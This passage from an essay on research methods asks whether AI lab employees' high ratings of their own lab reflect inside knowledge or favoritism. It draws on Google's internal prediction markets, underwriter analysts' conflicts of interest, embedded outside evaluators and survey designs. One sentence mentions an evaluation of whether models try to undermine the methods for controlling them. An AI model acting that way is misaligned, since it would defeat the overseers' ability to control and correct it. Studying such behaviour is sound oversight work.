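A lower squared error means a more accurate forecast. A 65% forecast of an event that happens is off by 0.35, so its squared error is about 0.12. Inside knowledge cuts the average squared error from 0.248 to 0.052. Loyalty hardly changes the average squared error, but it lowers the average forecast to 30% when 40% of the events happened.

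The staff in the last column are far more accurate than outsiders but too optimistic. Researchers who checked only accuracy would probably miss the favoritism, because it adds just 0.01 to the squared error. Researchers should report the average forecast separately and check whether Lab A's staff are also too optimistic about rivals. If the staff underestimate the chance of bad events at other labs by six points, only four of the ten points by which they underestimate it at Lab A are specific to their own lab.

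Five events are too few to test for bias. If bad events happen 40% of the time, the share that happens among n independent events has a standard error of √(0.24/n), which is 22 points for five events. Detecting a ten-point bias would require a standard error of about five points, and that takes 96 events, or about 20 at each of five labs. Even then, the test would measure only the average bias across the labs. Events at one lab also aren't fully independent, since a single failed training run could delay a model, its safety report and its outside tests.

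Labs also control some of the evidence. If a lab hides its security breaches, staff who predicted none will look accurate. Questions about events that outsiders can see, such as a missed publication date, work better.

### Google's internal prediction markets

Google ran something close to this test on itself. From April 2005 to September 2007, its employees could bet play money on 270 questions, such as whether the company would add chat to Gmail by the end of the quarter. Google converted their winnings into raffle tickets for prizes. Each bet paid one unit if the event happened, so a price of 0.46 meant a forecast of a 46% chance.

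Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied questions with two possible answers, one of them better for Google. That answer traded at 46% on average, but its buyers lost an average of 26 points, so it came true only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. As Cowgill et al. point out, bad luck is an unlikely explanation because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

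*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 points across all the questions with a clearly better answer. They were overpriced by 24 points on questions about finishing projects on time, but underpriced by 11 points on questions about news from outside the company, so employees weren't optimistic about everything.

Inside knowledge should have helped Google employees bet on their own projects, but their earnings weren't clearly different from other traders'. Their friends at the company made unusually optimistic bets. The project members seemed optimistic too, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters, who probably knew a lot about the company without being responsible for the project, were less optimistic and made more money.

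New employees were also more optimistic than others. This could be self-selection, if people who were already optimistic about Google were more likely to join it. It could also be inexperience. Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time, and new employees, most of whom came straight from university, may have mistaken these targets for forecasts.

The overall bias was about 21 points at the start of the period and had disappeared by the end. Experienced traders bet against it, and unsuccessful ones tended to drop out. A study of AI labs should therefore report its first round of forecasts separately, since later rounds would partly measure how well staff had learned from their mistakes. Employees also overpriced good outcomes by an extra three or four points after a day on which Google's share price rose 2%, so a lab's staff could look more biased than usual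 if they were surveyed just after the lab's share price jumped.

Some employees may have bet on success to please their managers, but others were willing to bet on failure. For six quarters in a row, Google failed to hire an executive for an important project, as employees' bets had predicted. A senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company".

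The markets can't show how much of the optimism was favoritism, because employees didn't forecast the same kinds of events at rival companies. If Google's staff had been just as optimistic about Microsoft's deadlines, the cause would have been a general tendency to underestimate how long projects take. Results from other companies fit either explanation. Ford's employees were too optimistic about which new car features would appeal to focus groups. At Koch Industries, where employees mostly forecast economic and political events, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias.

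Managers may not welcome this kind of test. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted prediction markets that had forecast problems with projects. Google avoided the questions that mattered most to its share price because the answers could have become inside information. Lawyers at a publicly traded AI lab might raise the same objection to forecasts of safety incidents.

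### Analysts who rated their own bank's clients

Research on stock analysts tested more directly whether insiders' ratings reflect knowledge or bias. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter manages the sale and examines the company closely. The bank's analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the shares. They may know more about the company than other analysts, but they also have reason to please it because it is the bank's client.

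*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. It compared 112 "buy" recommendations from the lead underwriters' analysts with 102 from analysts at other firms. If the underwriters' analysts had better information and used it honestly, the shares they recommended should have done better than those the other analysts recommended.

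Over the next year, those shares returned an average of 5.3 percentage points less than shares in companies of a similar size, while the shares that other analysts recommended returned 13.1 points more.

Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies, which tests whether underwriters did worse because they employed worse analysts. Of the 14 banks, 12 did better with the other companies. If being a client made no difference, 12 or more of the 14 would do so less than 1% of the time. The banks' analysts could evaluate companies reasonably well but were worse at it when the company was a client.

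Investors seemed to correct for some of the bias, but not all of it. Share prices rose by 2.7% around a recommendation from the company's own underwriter and by 4.4% around one from another firm, although chance could explain that difference. If investors had fully corrected for the bias, the two groups of shares should have performed about equally well afterward. People who discount what lab employees say about their own lab may likewise discount it too little.

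Self-selection could also explain these results. A bank may win a company's business partly because it values the company more highly than other banks do, so its analysts may sincerely overrate the company from the start (the winner's curse). Michaely and Womack couldn't rule this out using share prices, so they asked 26 finance professionals whether they found self-selection or conflict of interest the more convincing explanation. Twenty-three chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers are notable because they reflect badly on their own industry, but they are only opinions about the cause.

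Later evidence on analysts is mixed. Puckett (2004) found that underwriters' analysts were too optimistic about companies' long-term growth but found no such optimism in their recommendations. Bias can therefore appear in one kind of judgment and not in another, so it makes sense to collect both forecasts and ratings from lab staff.

The winner's curse could affect job applicants too. Suppose Labs A and B both deserve a 6, and every applicant misjudges each of them by one point, upward or downward at random. Applicants join the lab they rate higher, or toss a coin if the two are tied. Three-quarters of them join a lab they rate 7, and the rest rate both labs 5. The new employees therefore rate their own lab 6.5 on average and the other lab 5.5, even before they have had time to become loyal to their employer.

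Their forecasts would probably be too optimistic as well. An outcome test can therefore show that staff overrate their lab, but not whether they already overrated it when they joined.

### Informed outsiders

An informed outsider is an assessor who sees much of what staff see but isn't employed by the lab. If inside knowledge explains the staff's high ratings, informed outsiders should rate the lab about as highly as staff do.

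Two labs began admitting such people in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

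Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

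In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods for controlling them. Apollo can also publicly describe the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

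OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

None of these agreements is known to include a rating comparable to the staff's, but the assessors could answer the same questionnaire. Suppose Lab A's staff rate it 8, a panel using public evidence rates it 6, and the embedded assessors rate it 7.5. If the three groups are equally lenient, inside knowledge could explain 1.5 points of the two-point gap between staff and panel, and favoritism at most about half a point. If the assessors instead rated the lab 5, they would have seen something that made it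 look worse than its public record. The staff's rating would then be three points too high by the assessors' standard, though only two points above the panel's.

Assessors may be more or less lenient than staff, so each should rate several labs. METR is well placed to do this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But an assessor with much wider access at one lab than another would share some of the staff's unequal knowledge of the labs.

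The average of a team of six is also imprecise. If individual assessors' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average has a standard error of 0.6, larger than the half point left for favoritism in the example. The true error could be larger still, because colleagues from one organization may share opinions, as lab staff do.

Embedded assessors may have loyalties of their own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research center that hosts some lab staff. Existing friendships could raise METR's ratings of a lab, and working in the lab's offices could create new friendships.

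Researchers could check for this by asking assessors to rate the lab before they start and again after several months. A colleague who had read the same documents but never worked in the building could rate it at both times too. If only the embedded assessors' ratings rose, personal contact could be the cause, but the assessors may also have learned things from staff that weren't in the documents.

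### The same file for everyone

Few outsiders will ever have that kind of access, so researchers can also reduce differences in knowledge by giving all raters the same information. They would write a short file on each lab covering, for example, how long outsiders tested its latest models, which commitments it kept and what incidents it reported. Each lab could correct factual errors in its file but not choose what went into it. A random half of each lab's staff would read all the files before rating the labs, and the other half would rate the labs without reading them.

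Suppose the average own-lab effect is 1.6 points without the files and 0.7 with them. Differences in knowledge of the facts in the files would then explain 0.9 points. This comparison can be fairly precise: with 250 people in each half, and a standard deviation of two points in how much individuals favor their own lab, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 0.18. Opinions that colleagues share distort this comparison less than they distort an ordinary cross-rating survey, because they affect both halves.

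The remaining 0.7 points could still partly reflect inside knowledge, since employees know things about their own lab that aren't in its file. A follow-up question can ask about this without requiring them to reveal secrets, "Do you know of anything important that is missing from this file, and would it raise or lower a fair reader's rating?" If most of Lab A's staff answer "lower" but still rate the lab higher than outsiders who read the same file do, the missing facts can't justify their higher rating.

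Researchers can remove more of the inside knowledge by asking about an event that never happened. For example:

> Suppose that a week before a planned release, [lab] finds that its new model sometimes gives dangerous advice. It adds a filter that blocks most of these answers and releases the model on schedule. How responsible is this decision?

Half of each lab's staff would see Lab A's name in the brackets, and the other half would see Lab B's. The text should say that the event is invented, so it doesn't start a rumor.

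| Who rates the decision | When Lab A makes it | When Lab B makes it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff of Lab A | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Staff of Lab B | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Lab A's staff rate the decision 1.2 points higher when their own lab makes it, and Lab B's staff rate it 0.8 points higher when theirs does, an average of one point. If these differences only reflected a better reputation for Lab A, both groups would have rated Lab A's decision higher. The pattern is close to the definition of in-group favoritism, because the conduct is identical and only the lab's name changes.

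Employees might still fill in missing details from experience. Someone at Lab A may know that its filters usually work well and assume that this one would too. Adding details, such as the share of dangerous answers the filter blocks, leaves less to assume. But a longer description takes more time to read and may begin to resemble something that happened at one of the labs.

### People who join and leave

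Following the same people over time is the best way to measure self-selection. Researchers would ask a large group of potential recruits to rate every lab, then ask them again a year after some of them had joined one. The first survey should come before they apply, because people who have accepted a job offer may already be persuading themselves that they chose well.

Suppose the researchers compare people who join Lab A with similar people who take jobs outside the AI labs.

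| Who rates Lab A | Before applying | A year after starting work |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who joined Lab A | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| People who took jobs outside the labs | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.9 |

After a year, the two groups' ratings differ by 1.9 points. One point of that difference existed before anyone applied, so it comes from self-selection. The people who joined Lab A then raised their ratings by 1.2 points, while the others raised theirs by 0.3, perhaps because Lab A had a good year. That leaves 0.9 points for change on the job. A researcher who surveyed these people only after the year would see just the 1.9-point difference and might attribute all of it to loyalty.

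That 0.9 can include both favoritism and inside knowledge. The new employees' ratings of rivals can help separate the two, since working at Lab A teaches them much less about Lab B. If their ratings of Lab B fall by half a point over the year and the comparison group's don't, favoritism becomes a more likely explanation. However, new employees may also hear accurate criticism of Lab B from colleagues who used to work there.

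Such a study would have to survey many more people than it could follow into the labs. If 5% of final-year doctoral students in machine learning joined one of the labs, researchers would have to survey 2,000 students to follow 100 recruits. With five labs, that would average only 20 recruits per lab. The study would also miss experienced engineers, who rarely come straight from a university.

People who leave a lab provide a further test, because they are no longer members but still know most of what they knew as insiders. If favoritism raised their rating of the lab, the rating should fall after they leave, whereas if inside knowledge raised it, it should stay about the same, at least until that knowledge goes out of date.

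Comparing the ratings of employees who left a lab with those of employees who stayed can overstate the effect of membership, because leavers aren't a random sample of staff. Suppose 100 employees of Lab A rate it 8.2 on average, and 20 of them leave over the next few months. The leavers had rated it 6.0, and the 80 who stayed had rated it 8.75. Six months later, the leavers rate it 5.5. That is 3.25 points below the stayers' 8.75, but 2.75 points of the gap existed while everyone still worked there. The leavers' own ratings fell by only half a point.

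Even that half point may have causes other than favoritism wearing off. Whatever made these people quit may have continued to lower their opinion, or they may have joined a rival and become loyal to it. But leavers who still own shares in the lab have a reason to keep speaking well of it. The most useful leavers are those who leave for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the lab, such as interns and visiting researchers on fixed-term contracts. They could rate the labs before they arrive, in their last week and six months later. Interns who hope for a permanent job may stay loyal for longer, so researchers should also ask them whether they want one.

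Former employees who speak publicly are an even more unusual group. Fortune described employees who publicly broke with their companies and asked former colleagues to consider whether they should keep building such a dangerous technology. People who leave on good terms, or for a higher salary, have less reason to write an open letter.

Shaya Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, published by December 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. Zarkesh's view of OpenAI and its chief executive improved after leaving Anthropic, as one would expect if working there had encouraged a low opinion of its rival. But Zarkesh attributed the change to conversations with people in the AI industry and the media, so new information could also explain it. EconoTimes reported that Zarkesh's confidence in Anthropic's ability to improve the world had already declined before the departure,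 so leaving can't have caused all of that decline.

Zarkesh also credited Anthropic with attracting altruistic people and praised its research and policy work, so the letter doesn't read like a simple switch of loyalty. It is useful testimony about how one employee came to see a rival differently. Researchers would need ratings from before and after many departures to learn whether this is common, including ratings from people who never wrote about leaving.

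### Political donations and other behavior

Employees' actions can sometimes reveal opinions they wouldn't give in a survey. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who supported states' right to regulate AI safety. Pho and Waldron found that the OpenAI employees who donated the most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. That put them on the same side as Anthropic's employees and executives.

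These donations are good evidence that some OpenAI employees were willing to spend their own money opposing one of their bosses. Loyalty to the company clearly didn't determine their politics. The donations are much weaker evidence of what they thought of Anthropic. Someone could support Bores because they trusted Anthropic's judgment on regulation, or because they didn't trust any lab, including Anthropic, to behave well without regulation. Someone who thought OpenAI was the safest lab could also want a law that made its competitors meet the same standard.

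The total also gives large donors more weight than a survey would, since one person who gives $200,000 counts as much as 200 colleagues who give $1,000 each. Counting donors instead of dollars would help, but it would still leave out everyone who gave nothing, including staff who aren't allowed to donate because they aren't US citizens or permanent residents. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of donors and non-donors at each lab to rate all the labs. If OpenAI's donors rated Anthropic higher than their colleagues did, the donations would be some evidence of how donors view a rival, but if the two groups gave similar ratings, the donations would mostly reflect views on regulation.

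*Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) raises the same problem. It quotes a February 2026 letter calling for solidarity among the companies against pressure from the Department of War. The signers defended a competitor in public, so rivalry hadn't made them hostile to it in every respect. But they could defend its right to refuse a government demand without thinking that it tests its models well, and they may have expected their own employer to face the same demand next.
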